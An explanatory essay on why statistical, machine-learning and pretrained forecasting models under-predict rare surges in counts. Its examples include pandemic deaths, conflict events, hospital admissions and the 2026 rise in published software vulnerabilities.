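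Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, reply that the criticism of point forecasts doesn't apply to serious modellers, who would use a full predictive distribution for anything so skewed. They mostly object to forecasts that were far too high. One hospital's model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, and 896 people died. They argue that planning for extremes is sensible early on, when little is known, but that forecasters should drop implausible extremes as evidence accumulates. They also want forecasters to give the same attention to extreme harms from lockdowns. In the published version, they add that averages may become reliable again once there are plenty of data. Taleb and colleagues disagree. They think the scale of a pandemic may change as people learn more about it, but that the tail stays as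 heavy as before.

The two sides also disagree about the 72 epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues call them a badly biased sample of the most famous outbreaks, which leaves out millions of small ones. Taleb and colleagues answer that they were studying only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random selections of 30 from the 72 give similar values of α. That threshold justifies leaving out outbreaks with a handful of deaths. But Ioannidis and colleagues also think that thousands of outbreaks above the threshold may be missing, and resampling the same 72 cannot test for that. If most of the missing outbreaks are near the threshold, the tail may look heavier than it is. The mean number of deaths must be finite because the world's population is finite, but it can still be useless if it depends mostly on events larger than any on record.

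The two sides disagree less about point forecasts than their tone suggests, since neither defends a single number as a summary of a very skewed risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless but added that forecasting distributions is really hard. Taleb and colleagues think the problem is worse, because a distribution built from past data leaves out extremes that have not happened yet.

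The same difficulty can make forecasts of event counts too low. Suppose a place has a 0.1% chance each month of 10,000 deaths and no deaths otherwise, so the mean is 10 a month. A ten-year record has an 89% chance of containing no deaths, and a forecaster who uses its average will then forecast 0. If the record contains one disaster, the forecast will be 83. Forecasts from many such records would average about 10, the true mean, but most of them would be 0. Unlike the flatness of a good forecast, this is an estimation error, and pooling data from many similar places can reduce it.

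### Grouping cases by forecast

To find out whether flat forecasts are honest or biased, one should group cases by what the forecaster said beforehand. Among all the cases with a forecast of 10, the average outcome should be 10, and likewise for every other value:

E[Y | forecast = f] = f

Lerch and colleagues show that when forecasters make the best possible use of their information and report the mean, the average count following a given forecast equals that forecast. If forecasts of 10 were followed by 15 events on average, the forecaster could improve by forecasting 15 instead.

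All three forecasters in the last table pass this check. The average outcome is 2 for the one who always forecasts 2, and it is 16.4 when the best-informed one forecasts 16.4. Forecasts made with the shared smearing factor fail, because cases with a forecast of 5.0 average 2 events and those with a forecast of 11.6 average 18. A median or a converted log mean will usually fail too, like the forecast of 0.59 deaths where the average is 10. Failing shows that the forecast isn't a mean, but it may still be correct as another quantity, such as a median. A median is correct if at least half of the outcomes are at or below it and at least half are at or above it.

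A forecast can pass without being informative, as the constant 2 does, and passing does not test the rest of the distribution. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) compares a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution, both with a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. A forecast of 0.4 passes for both, although the chance of more than three events is 34 times higher under the negative binomial.

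The check also needs many cases. With a 10% chance of 100 deaths, the standard deviation of the outcome is 30. The average of 100 independent cases has a standard error of 3, so an average of 5 or 15 would be weak evidence against a forecast of 10.

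## What flexible models add to the shortfall

Even a forecaster who makes the best use of the available information will under-predict most surges. Fitted models often under-predict them by more, because several standard fitting steps pull forecasts towards typical values. Analysts take these steps mainly to keep a flexible model from fitting noise, and most of the steps reduce the average error. But the errors they add fall mostly in the few months with very high counts.

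### Penalties and quiet validation data

A regression with many predictors will fit chance patterns unless its coefficients are constrained. The usual method is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Bayesian shrinkage priors work in much the same way.

Suppose next week's expected count is (1 + x)^0.8, where x is this week's count, and that x is 0 in 90% of weeks and 99 in the other 10%. The true mean is 1 after a quiet week and 40 after a violent one. A Poisson regression with a penalty might shrink the exponent to 0.6. Analysts usually leave the intercept out of the penalty, so it rises until the average forecast equals the average count. The forecasts are then 2 after a quiet week and 31 after a violent one. If a week has 999 events, the true mean for the next week is 251, but the forecast is 124.

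Grouping cases by forecast would reveal this error, since forecasts of 31 precede an average of 40 events, but the training data may contain too few surges to show it. Weeks with x = 0 carry no information about the exponent, because 1 raised to any power is 1, so the penalty has the most influence where surges are rarest. Dropping the penalty is also risky, because an exponent estimated from a handful of surges could just as easily be too high. In their study of political events in the news, Huang and colleagues compromised by using a shrinkage prior to select predictors and then refitting the model without it, partly to reduce the bias on large effects.

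Analysts typically choose the strength of a penalty by trying several values on a validation period, and a quiet period can mislead them. Take the forecast 2 + w(x − 2), where x is this week's count and the weight w determines how closely the forecast follows it. In a quiet year of independent counts with a mean of 2, this week's count doesn't help predict next week's, so the best w is 0. During a war, when violence persists from week to week, the best w might be 0.8. An analyst who tunes w on the quiet year will forecast 2 after a week with 40 deaths, whereas a weight of 0.8 would give about 32. The same can happen when choosing the depth of a tree or when to stop training a network.

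### Trees and the training maximum

A regression tree sorts past cases into groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average outcome in the leaf to which a new case belongs. Here are eight invented months of training data:

| Deaths this month | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths next month | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the tree may split the months once, with at least two months in each leaf. The split with the lowest squared error separates the last two months from the other six, and the leaves average 40 and 3. If a later month has 400 deaths, the tree forecasts 40 for the month after. It can never forecast more than 40, although one training month was followed by 50 deaths. Requiring four months per leaf to guard against noise lowers the highest possible forecast to 23.5.

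A random forest averages many such trees, so its forecasts cannot exceed the largest outcome in the training data either. Boosted trees, which add up many small corrections, can exceed it, but they too give the same forecast after 4,000 deaths as after 400 if both numbers are above the training range.

A tree model can avoid this limit by forecasting growth instead of counts. In the two most violent months, deaths grew by factors of 1.5 and 1.25. A leaf that averages these factors would multiply the previous month's deaths by 1.375, so it would forecast 550 deaths after a month with 400. This improves the forecast only if violence on this scale grows as it did at lower levels. Growth factors are also undefined after a month with no deaths.

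### Networks trained on compressed counts

Neural networks have no such built-in maximum, but their developers usually train them on compressed values. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting network from Amazon that subtracts a series' past mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, or arcsinh, which is nearly linear close to zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. In a series with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 7.5, counts of 22, 220 and 2,200 become 1.6, 4.1 and 6.4. The purpose is to make training less sensitive to outliers, which in event data are the surges.

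One network has to forecast many series and cannot fit them all perfectly. On the compressed scale, large misses on large counts add relatively little to the training loss, so training does less to reduce them. The compression doesn't by itself bias a forecast quantile, because the 90% quantile of the transformed count is the transform of the 90% quantile of the original count.

Many of these networks learn to forecast quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, this loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 times the excess if it is below. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, a report on a forecasting model from the software company Datadog, point out that the slope of this loss does not depend on the size of the miss. An outcome 10,000 above the forecast pushes the forecast up no harder than an outcome 1 above it,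 whereas under squared error the push would be 10,000 times as strong. That is correct for a quantile, which depends only on how often outcomes exceed it. But if a network's highest quantile is 90%, the loss barely trains it to predict how large the top tenth of outcomes are.

### A test on news of conflict

Huang and colleagues compared two networks, both trained on logged counts, with a simpler regression. They used the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT), which extracts political events from news reports. They counted events each week from February 2015 to December 2025 in 40 regions in and around eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each combination of region, actor (one of seven countries) and event type (consultations, threats, assaults or fights) had its own series, for a total of 1,120.

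They analysed the data twice, ending training in January 2020 for the Russia–Ukraine analysis and in January 2021 for the Israel–Palestine analysis. They used the next 52 weeks for validation and the rest for testing, so the training data included neither the 2022 invasion of Ukraine nor the escalation of October 2023.

One network was a temporal fusion transformer, which learns how much weight to give each past week. The other, TSMixer, uses simpler layers to combine information across weeks and series. Huang and colleagues trained both to minimise the absolute error of log(1 + count), which is lowest on average when the forecast is the median. They then kept the networks fixed and used their output, together with the last two weeks' counts, in a negative binomial regression that produced the predictive distributions. For sparse series, defined here as those with at least 65% zeros, this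 regression included an extra probability of zero. The competing model, which had no network, was a negative binomial regression on the last two weeks' counts and on other series that the shrinkage prior had selected.

In the table below, the error is the mean absolute error of the median forecast on the scale log₁₀(1 + count). The tail gap is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the share of weeks above the 97.5% quantile and the intended 2.5%, averaged over series.

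| Analysis and model | Error, dense series | Tail gap, dense | Error, sparse series | Tail gap, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine: transformer | 0.411 | 6.5 | 0.263 | 4.8 |
| Israel–Palestine: TSMixer | 0.522 | 4.2 | 0.241 | 4.2 |
| Israel–Palestine: regression | 0.392 | 5.2 | 0.354 | 4.4 |
| Russia–Ukraine: transformer | 0.584 | 8.5 | 0.234 | 5.0 |
| Russia–Ukraine: TSMixer | 0.883 | 8.8 | 0.230 | 5.3 |
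| Russia–Ukraine: regression | 0.391 | 4.3 | 0.275 | 4.0 |

The regression had the lowest error on dense series in both analyses. For Russia and Ukraine, its typical error was a factor of about 2.5 in 1 + count, compared with 3.8 for the transformer and 7.6 for TSMixer. TSMixer had the lowest error on sparse series, where a median forecast near zero is usually close to the outcome.

All the tail gaps are large. A model whose quantile is never exceeded has a gap of only 2.5 points, so an average above 2.5 means some series had too many exceedances. Chance would produce an average gap of slightly less than one point in dense series if the forecasts were calibrated and the weeks independent. But the gaps varied widely between series, and the averages cover only the 971 and 969 series for which all three models produced forecasts. Neither measure shows how far the forecasts fell short in the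 largest surges.

A simulation with a known process shows more clearly how the intervals went wrong. The test period had 50 weeks, so a calibrated 97.5% quantile should have about one exceedance. The table counts exceedances for one dense and one sparse series:

| Model | Dense series | Sparse series |
|---|---|---|
| True process, with known parameters | 3 | 0 |
| Regression on selected predictors | 3 | 0 |
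| Transformer | 3 | 0 |
| TSMixer | 10 | 6 |
| Regression on all 99 candidate predictors | 1 | 1 |

TSMixer's intervals were much too narrow. The regression on all predictors seems to have the best counts, but its intervals for the sparse series were too wide to be of much use for spotting surges. Its median forecasts also had an error 42% larger than those from the true process. These results come from a single simulated run, and TSMixer's problem did not carry over consistently to the news data, where it had the smallest tail gaps for Israel and Palestine and the largest for Russia and Ukraine.

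A likely reason for narrow intervals is that a flexible network fits its training weeks more closely than new ones. If the negative binomial regression is fitted to those same weeks, it will underestimate the dispersion because the errors are smaller there. Huang and colleagues therefore added the validation weeks when they fitted this regression for the news data. They still treated the network's output as fixed, which ignores uncertainty about the network itself.

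They also followed one dense series, fights initiated by Israel in a single region, through October 2023. In the weeks just before the escalation, counts exceeded the 97.5% quantile of all three models. Afterwards, the regression's interval moved up to the new level, while the networks' intervals widened more, which made their alerts less specific.

### What current pretrained models do with large values

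Several companies now train one large network on a huge collection of time series, and users can apply the network to their own data without further training. The original Chronos, from 2024, sorted scaled values into bins of equal width and forecast a bin. Because the bins are fixed, no forecast can go above the highest one.

Newer models have mostly replaced bins with quantiles. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes how Chronos-Bolt, an intermediate version, already forecasts quantiles directly. The same is true of these four models:

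| Model | Developer | Scaling | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | standardised, then arcsinh | 21, from 1% to 99% |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | standardised, then arcsinh | 9, from 10% to 90% |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | standardised | 9, from 10% to 90% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | standardised, strong trends removed | 9, from 10% to 90% |

A highest quantile of 90% is a severe limit for forecasting rare surges. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, note that the widest interval TimesFM-3 can provide is 80%. If a place has a 9% chance of 1,000 deaths and otherwise none, the correct value for all nine quantiles is 0, just as it is for a place with no risk. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes a model with 99 quantiles, the highest of which is 99%. Even a correct 99% quantile would be 0 for a typical cell in the VIEWS conflict data, where nearly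 all grid-cell-months are zero.

Earlier versions of Toto and Moirai forecast whole distributions by mixing several simpler ones. Khwaja and colleagues dropped the mixture in Toto 2.0 because training became unstable, including when predictions approached zero. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) found in *Moirai 2.0* that the mixture was less effective in practice and harder to train.

Moirai 2.0 may also be trained on fewer surges. Liu and colleagues standardise each training sample by the mean and spread of its first 30%. To keep training stable, they discard samples whose remaining 70% differs greatly from the first 30%. This probably removes series that start quietly and then surge.

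Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with other models that forecast extreme quantiles, using 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on three collections of benchmark series. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons of interval score or coverage. These benchmarks cover fields such as energy, retail and web services, and average coverage across them is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts surges in mostly quiet series.

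### How pretrained models perform on sparse counts

*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested 12 pretrained models on five sparse datasets: customer purchases, two sets of shop sales, taxi pickups and web page views. Each model ranked the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to have any activity. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one, the best model beat a simple reference, such as the average seasonal pattern, by at most 0.031.

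Seven of the models issue the median as their point forecast, which should be 0 for any day with less than a 50% chance of activity. Every test window contained some activity, but on four of the datasets these models forecast almost nothing for the entire window in 11% to 54% of cases. Ranking days by the average of a model's quantiles instead of the median helped most of the seven models and raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057.

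The networks contained more information about the timing of activity than their point forecasts did. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained simple linear classifiers on the internal representations of six of the models, using records of which days had activity. These classifiers ranked days better than the same model's point forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. The study measured only timing, so it does not show whether the models underestimate the size of a surge.

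Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 on simulated demand that was zero in 70% of periods and found no advantage over simple benchmarks. Demand in their simulation was independent from one period to the next, so its timing had no pattern for any model to learn.

Pretrained models do better on denser data. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with an ensemble of specialist models on rates of respiratory illness in 31 European countries between October 2024 and January 2026. Chronos-2 was competitive one week ahead and significantly better at longer lead times. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) reports that most pretrained models also beat a seasonal baseline and boosted trees on records of business processes, including hospital billing. Both studies report accuracy over all periods together, which a model can improve without predicting surges any better.

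### Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities

Forecasters often combine several models, and how they combine them affects the upper tail of the forecast. Suppose model A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 10 deaths, while model B gives a 60% chance of no deaths and a 40% chance of 200 deaths.

Averaging probabilities gives each outcome the mean of its two probabilities, while averaging quantiles takes the mean of the two counts at each quantile level. At the 80% level, for example, A's quantile is 0 and B's is 200, so averaging quantiles gives 100.

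| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Possible counts | 0 (75%), 10 (5%), 200 (20%) | 0 (60%), 100 (30%), 105 (10%) |
| Mean | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Standard deviation | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of 200 deaths | 20% | 0% |

Averaging quantiles and mixing always give the same mean, but here averaging quantiles has removed the chance of 200 deaths and introduced counts of 100 and 105, which had zero probability under both models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory, who averaged quantiles to combine three classical models, also note that this gives a narrower distribution than mixing when the models disagree.

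If one of the two models is right and we can't tell which, averaging probabilities is correct. Averaging quantiles makes more sense when the models agree on the shape of the distribution and differ only by small errors in its level. When forecasts differ but are each calibrated, averaging their probabilities tends to produce a distribution that is too wide.

### Forecasting when bursts occur and how large they are

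One proposed fix is to forecast the timing and size of bursts separately. *NetBurst* (Guthula, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer network traffic, measured in bytes per interval. It uses an activity threshold to reduce each series to two lists, the gaps between bursts and the burst sizes, and forecasts each list with a separate model. Both models use bins that hold equal shares of the training data rather than bins of equal width.

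The NetBurst paper tested its method on traffic from a campus and an internet backbone, and measured the size of the errors only at bursts. For campus traffic split by service, NetBurst's scaled error was 0.077, compared with 1.00 for DeepAR, an older neural forecaster, 2.29 for the pretrained model Lag-Llama, 18.1 for the original Chronos and 46.4 for N-BEATS, another neural network. The paper's headline result is that these competitors' errors were 13 to 605 times NetBurst's. For traffic grouped by computer or by subnetwork, the best competitor's error was only 1.2 to 2.5 times NetBurst's.

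Scoring only at bursts rewards false alarms, but Guthula and colleagues also reported the distance between the whole forecast series and the actual one. For service traffic, NetBurst's distance was equal to DeepAR's on the campus data and nine times as large on the backbone data. But DeepAR had learned to always forecast zero in sparse series, so a small distance does not show that a model can forecast bursts.

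In a later revision of the paper, Guthula, Wu and colleagues added newer competitors, including Chronos-2 and the first version of Toto. NetBurst's median percentage error at bursts was 116 and 90 times lower than the best competitor's on the two sets of service traffic, and 1.3 to 2 times lower on the other bursty traffic. A forecast of zero has an error of 1 on this measure, and the best competitors on service traffic had errors of 0.97 and 0.84, so they barely forecast the bursts. The test was still weighted towards bursts, because it left out series with fewer than three and cut every series off after its last one. NetBurst had a larger error than the best competitor on each of five smooth benchmark datasets, for example 0.11 against 0.07 on electricity use.

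Replacing equal-width bins with equal-share bins consistently reduced the errors, most of all on service traffic. However, each forecast is still the average of the training values in its bin, so no forecast burst can be larger than the average of the top bin.

Completely separating timing from size also reduces accuracy, because the two are related. When both forecasts shared one network in the revised version, the error on campus service traffic fell from 0.044 to 0.008. NetBurst also treats each burst as a single spike, so it doesn't show how the burst develops over time. That would matter to a hospital that needs to know how long a wave of admissions will last.

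### Giving surges more weight

Another common proposal is to copy surges in the training data or give them more weight. Suppose 1% of months have a surge of 100 deaths and the rest have no deaths. If an analyst copies each surge month until it appears 20 times, surges make up 16.8% of the training data. A model that fits these data well will forecast a 16.8% chance of a surge and a mean of 16.8 deaths, when the correct values are 1% and 1 death. The model can still rank places by risk.

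The correction is simple if the weights are known. When surges have w times the weight of other months and the model gives a surge probability q, the corrected probability is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 20 and q = 16.8%, this gives 1% again. For a whole predictive distribution, we divide each count's probability by that count's weight and rescale the results to add up to 1.

After this correction, the gain may be small. Weighting can help a model that would otherwise use nearly all its capacity to fit quiet months, but it adds no new surges. In a record of 1,000 months with ten surges, giving each surge month a weight of 20 and every other month a weight of 1 makes the estimates depend much more on those ten. The weighted record is then equivalent to only about 284 equally weighted months, by the standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

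Losses designed for extreme values can cause the same bias. Suppose an analyst multiplies the squared error by 1 + y, where y is the observed count, to give large outcomes more weight. If a place has a 10% chance of 100 deaths each month and otherwise has none, the best forecast under this loss is 92, although the mean is 10. Forecasting 92 every month nearly removes the shortfall in surges, but the forecast is far too high 90% of the time.

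Some kinds of weighting avoid this bias. Analysts can give more weight to months that looked dangerous beforehand, for instance because fighting had begun nearby. This doesn't change how often surges follow a given set of warning signs, so a sufficiently flexible model still learns the correct probabilities. Liu and colleagues mention another option, giving more weight to selected quantiles in the pinball loss. Each quantile keeps its correct target because the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. But extra weight on a 90% quantile doesn't show how far above it a surge might go.

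## Onsets, turning points and changes in the process that makes the events

Some surges begin without any sign in the series' past, so a model fitted to that past will miss them even if it fits perfectly. In an onset, events start after a long quiet spell, as when war breaks out in a peaceful country. At a turning point, a wave already under way speeds up, or stops growing and falls. The process can also change permanently, because events become more frequent or because someone starts recording events that used to go uncounted. The old model may still be right after an onset or a turning point, but after a permanent change it will be wrong until someone refits it to enough new data.

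### Onsets after a quiet spell

Self-excitation gives no warning of an onset, because after a long quiet spell past events add almost nothing to the current rate. Suppose a district averages one spontaneous attack every 50 months, and each attack triggers an average of 0.9 others, so quickly that a whole outbreak fits into one month. A forecaster who knows all this expects 0.2 attacks next month, which is a 2% chance of an outbreak times an average of ten attacks per outbreak. The forecast is the same in every quiet month, including the one just before an outbreak. The branching ratio affects how large the outbreak is likely to be, but not when it will start.

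Models of conflict deaths have the same problem, because their strongest predictor is usually the recent level of violence, which is zero in every quiet place. Analysts need other predictors to tell quiet places apart, and they have to estimate the effects of those predictors from a handful of onsets. Suppose a record covers 1,000 quiet country-months with an average onset risk of 1%, and disputed elections, present in 100 of those months, double the risk. About ten onsets should occur, fewer than two of them during disputed elections, and there is a one-in-six chance that none will occur during disputed elections. A model fitted to a record with none would show no added risk from disputed elections, even though they double it.

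Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and used the topics to predict outbreaks of conflict. Their forecasts had low precision, but they argue that acting on such forecasts can still save money because wars cost so much more than prevention.

In the first VIEWS competition, 15 teams forecast changes in deaths from fighting involving a state, for African countries and grid cells (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, 2022). The forecasts covered October 2020 to March 2021, two to seven months after the last available data, and the teams also made forecasts for an earlier test period. Most entries failed to beat a forecast of no change on the common metrics.

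One defence of the entries is that the metrics favoured forecasts of no change. As described earlier, Bracher and colleagues showed this convincingly for the score that penalised wrong directions, so losing to "no change" on that score is little evidence against a model. Squared error does not have this flaw, but anticipating onsets improves it only slightly. Suppose half of all quiet places have a 1% chance of 100 deaths and the other half have a 9% chance. On the log(1 + deaths) scale, a forecast of no change has a mean squared error of 1.07. A forecaster who knows which places have the higher risk gets 0.98, which is only 8% better.

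The test was also short, covering six months in about 50 countries, or some 300 country-months. The war that broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 could weigh heavily in any average over them. Vesco and colleagues (2022), in *United they stand*, found that an ensemble of the entries beat the average individual model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because under squared error an equally weighted average of forecasts can never do worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

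### Turning points within a wave

Once a wave has begun, recent counts are informative, but they can mislead near a turning point. Suppose a hospital has 100 admissions in week 1, 200 in week 2, and then the counts in the table below. One forecaster predicts that next week's count will equal this week's. Another multiplies this week's count by the latest growth factor.

| Week | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
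|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 400 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 150 |
| Same as last week | 200 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Same growth as last week | 400 | 800 | 900 | 417 | 180 |

Repeating the last count gives forecasts that are too low while the wave grows and too high once it falls. Repeating the last growth factor gives a forecast that is exactly right for week 3 but 80% too high for week 5. Longer lead times make the error worse. Used in week 3, the same method would have predicted 1,600 admissions for week 5, more than three times the actual number.

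Damping the growth reduces the error at the peak but increases the shortfall while counts are rising. If a forecaster in week 4 thinks the wave is as likely to turn as to continue, the predictive distribution should give substantial probability to counts near both 500 and 900, because a narrow interval around 700 would miss either outcome.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of groups and combined them into an ensemble. The Hub compared the forecasts with a baseline whose median was the latest observed count, as in the first method in the table. The forecasts of deaths were fairly good. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that about two-thirds of 27 models beat the baseline and that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate.

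Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat the baseline, but the coverage of their 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Forecasts also did badly when cases were falling fast. Deaths were probably easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by some weeks, so a turn in cases gives warning of a turn in deaths, whereas no equally good signal came before a turn in cases.

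The evaluators could only recognise these phases afterwards. Lopez and colleagues defined them by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Selecting weeks of rapid growth also tends to pick out weeks in which counts exceeded the forecasts. Suppose a calibrated forecaster issues the same 95% interval for the change in cases every week, and 2.5% of outcomes are above it. If an evaluator labels the 10% of weeks with the largest increases "growth", all the outcomes above the interval fall in those weeks, and the interval covers 75% of outcomes there.

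Selection probably does not explain all of the collapse in coverage. Over 17 months, calibrated 95% intervals should miss in fewer than four weeks per state on average. Three waves, each with three weeks at 50% coverage, would produce about 4.5 misses per state. But states tend to miss together when a new variant spreads, so the evidence amounts to three waves rather than thousands of separate failures. Grouping weeks by growth up to the forecast date would avoid the selection and give users a warning they could apply in real time.

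How well influenza models forecast depends on the season. In FluSight, a challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams forecast weekly hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) reports that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The FluSight ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. The paper concludes that even ensembles have difficulty forecasting when admissions change rapidly.

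The improvement may come from the baseline doing worse rather than the models getting better. Admissions in 2022–23 rose early and steeply and then fell, and a baseline that repeats the last count does badly when counts keep rising or falling. The forecasters also had little history to learn from, since hospitals only had to report flu admissions from February 2022.

### Software vulnerabilities in 2026

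The process that produces counts of published software flaws has changed. When someone discloses a flaw, one of several hundred authorised organisations can give it an identifier and publish a record in the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. On 11 February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) forecast a median of 59,427 new records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

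The 2026 CVE total passed 100,000 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 100,222 by the security firm VulnCheck that afternoon and one of 97,664 by the tracker CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025, so the 2026 total was already more than twice that with seven weeks left in the year.

Reports on how far the forecast missed often mix two February figures. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026), which describes FIRST's June update, reports that publications were running 46.3% above the earlier projection and gives that projection's median as 59,427. But the 46.3% is measured against a different figure, a monthly series that totals 43,757 for the year. It comes from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), which compares the 20,293 records published from January to April with the series' forecast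 of 13,873 for those months.

Gamblin also attributes this series to FIRST's February forecast, although FIRST's press release gives only the higher figure. Part of the difference might come from adding up monthly medians, which tends to give too low a total. A yearly total of 43,757 would have been 9% below 2025's. If we spread the median of 59,427 over the months in the same proportions, the excess for January to April is only 8%.

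| Forecast | Period | Forecast records | Published records | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, series totalling 43,757 | January–April | 13,873 | 20,293 | 46% |
| February, median of 59,427 | January–April | about 18,800 | 20,293 | 8% |
| Revised, series totalling 65,632 | May–August | 22,084 | 37,590 | 70% |

The last row shows the most serious failure. Gamblin's revised total of 65,632, which matches the roughly 66,000 in the June update, came from a model refitted to data through April. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counts 57,883 records in the first eight months, which leaves 37,590 for May to August. According to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), the total passed 66,000 in September.

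Gamblin used exponential smoothing, which moves its estimate of the current level part of the way towards each new count. Suppose the level jumps from 4,000 records a month to 8,000 and the method moves 30% of the way each month. Its next four forecasts are 5,200, 6,040, 6,628 and 7,040, all too low. A larger step would catch up sooner but would also overreact to a single burst. On 25 March, for example, publishers released 619 records, far above the usual daily number, because three happened to issue large batches together. After one high count, nobody can tell from the series alone whether the level has shifted. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence, such as the monthly forecasts being too low by 28%, 33%, 62% and 59% in the first four months.

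Gamblin warned that the revised model assumed current publishing conditions would persist. The main risk he described was a lower total if publishers finished clearing old backlogs. He also expected AI-assisted auditing to become significant in the second half of the year, but the projection was a single number with no interval to reflect either possibility.

### More flaws found or more flaws recorded

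To judge whether the new level will last, a forecaster has to know where the extra records came from. In the first four months, two publishers released 4,339 more records than in the same months of 2025, about two-thirds of the excess of 6,420. Gamblin attributes the excess almost entirely to them, which overstates their share. GitHub, which hosts open-source software, went from 785 records to 4,313, many of which gave identifiers to existing advisories that had lacked them. VulnCheck, which also publishes records for flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837.

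GitHub's growth came partly from new reports, not only from clearing old advisories. Vulnerabilities reported across GitHub quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, and a GitHub manager quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) adds that the number of different people reporting them more than doubled. Giving identifiers to old advisories would not increase the number of people reporting.

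Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* casts more doubt on AI's role. It fits a Poisson model with change points to monthly counts since 2017 and finds that growth sped up in October 2022, before AI could have had much effect. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific publishers had accelerated in the last 18 months. But a few publishers can produce most of the growth, as GitHub did early in 2026. The Poisson assumption is also doubtful for these data. A Poisson count with a mean of 4,500 a month has a standard deviation of 67, yet publications rose from 4,420 in February to 5,930 in March. Under a model that allows so little variation, ordinary fluctuations will look like strong evidence of a change.

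The best evidence that discovery has increased is an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI (2026), which counted only high- or critical-severity software flaws from a fixed list of 21 organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The monthly count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. New publishers cannot explain this increase, because the list was fixed.

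Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. Counts from a fixed list can also change when its members change how they publish. Linux kernel developers began issuing their own records in February 2024, which raised the counts without any change in the quality of the code.

These severe flaws account for more than a third of the rise in monthly disclosures from January to July. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January, more than 10,000 in July and a peak of 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Because August was the peak, the increase from January to July was at most about 5,700 a month. Severe flaws from Epoch AI's 21 organisations made up at least 2,000 of that.

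The number of these flaws that AI found is much less certain. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws explicitly credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is roughly 3% of the records published in those months, and it is a minimum because people who find flaws need not mention their tools. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that by November VulnCheck thought researchers had found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI, though this was an expert judgement rather than a count.

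Changes in who published records, and how, account for much of the excess up to April, when Gamblin put the share of AI-discovered flaws below 1%. The much larger rise after April looks mostly like new discovery, probably with AI playing a major part. The difference matters for a forecast because a backlog of old advisories runs out, while better tools can keep finding flaws as long as any remain.

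### What the wide interval was worth

FIRST deserves credit for publishing a distribution that gave some probability to a year like this one. In February, a forecaster who extended recent growth would have had no reason to mention 100,000, but FIRST called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible in its release and advised organisations to make contingency plans for them.

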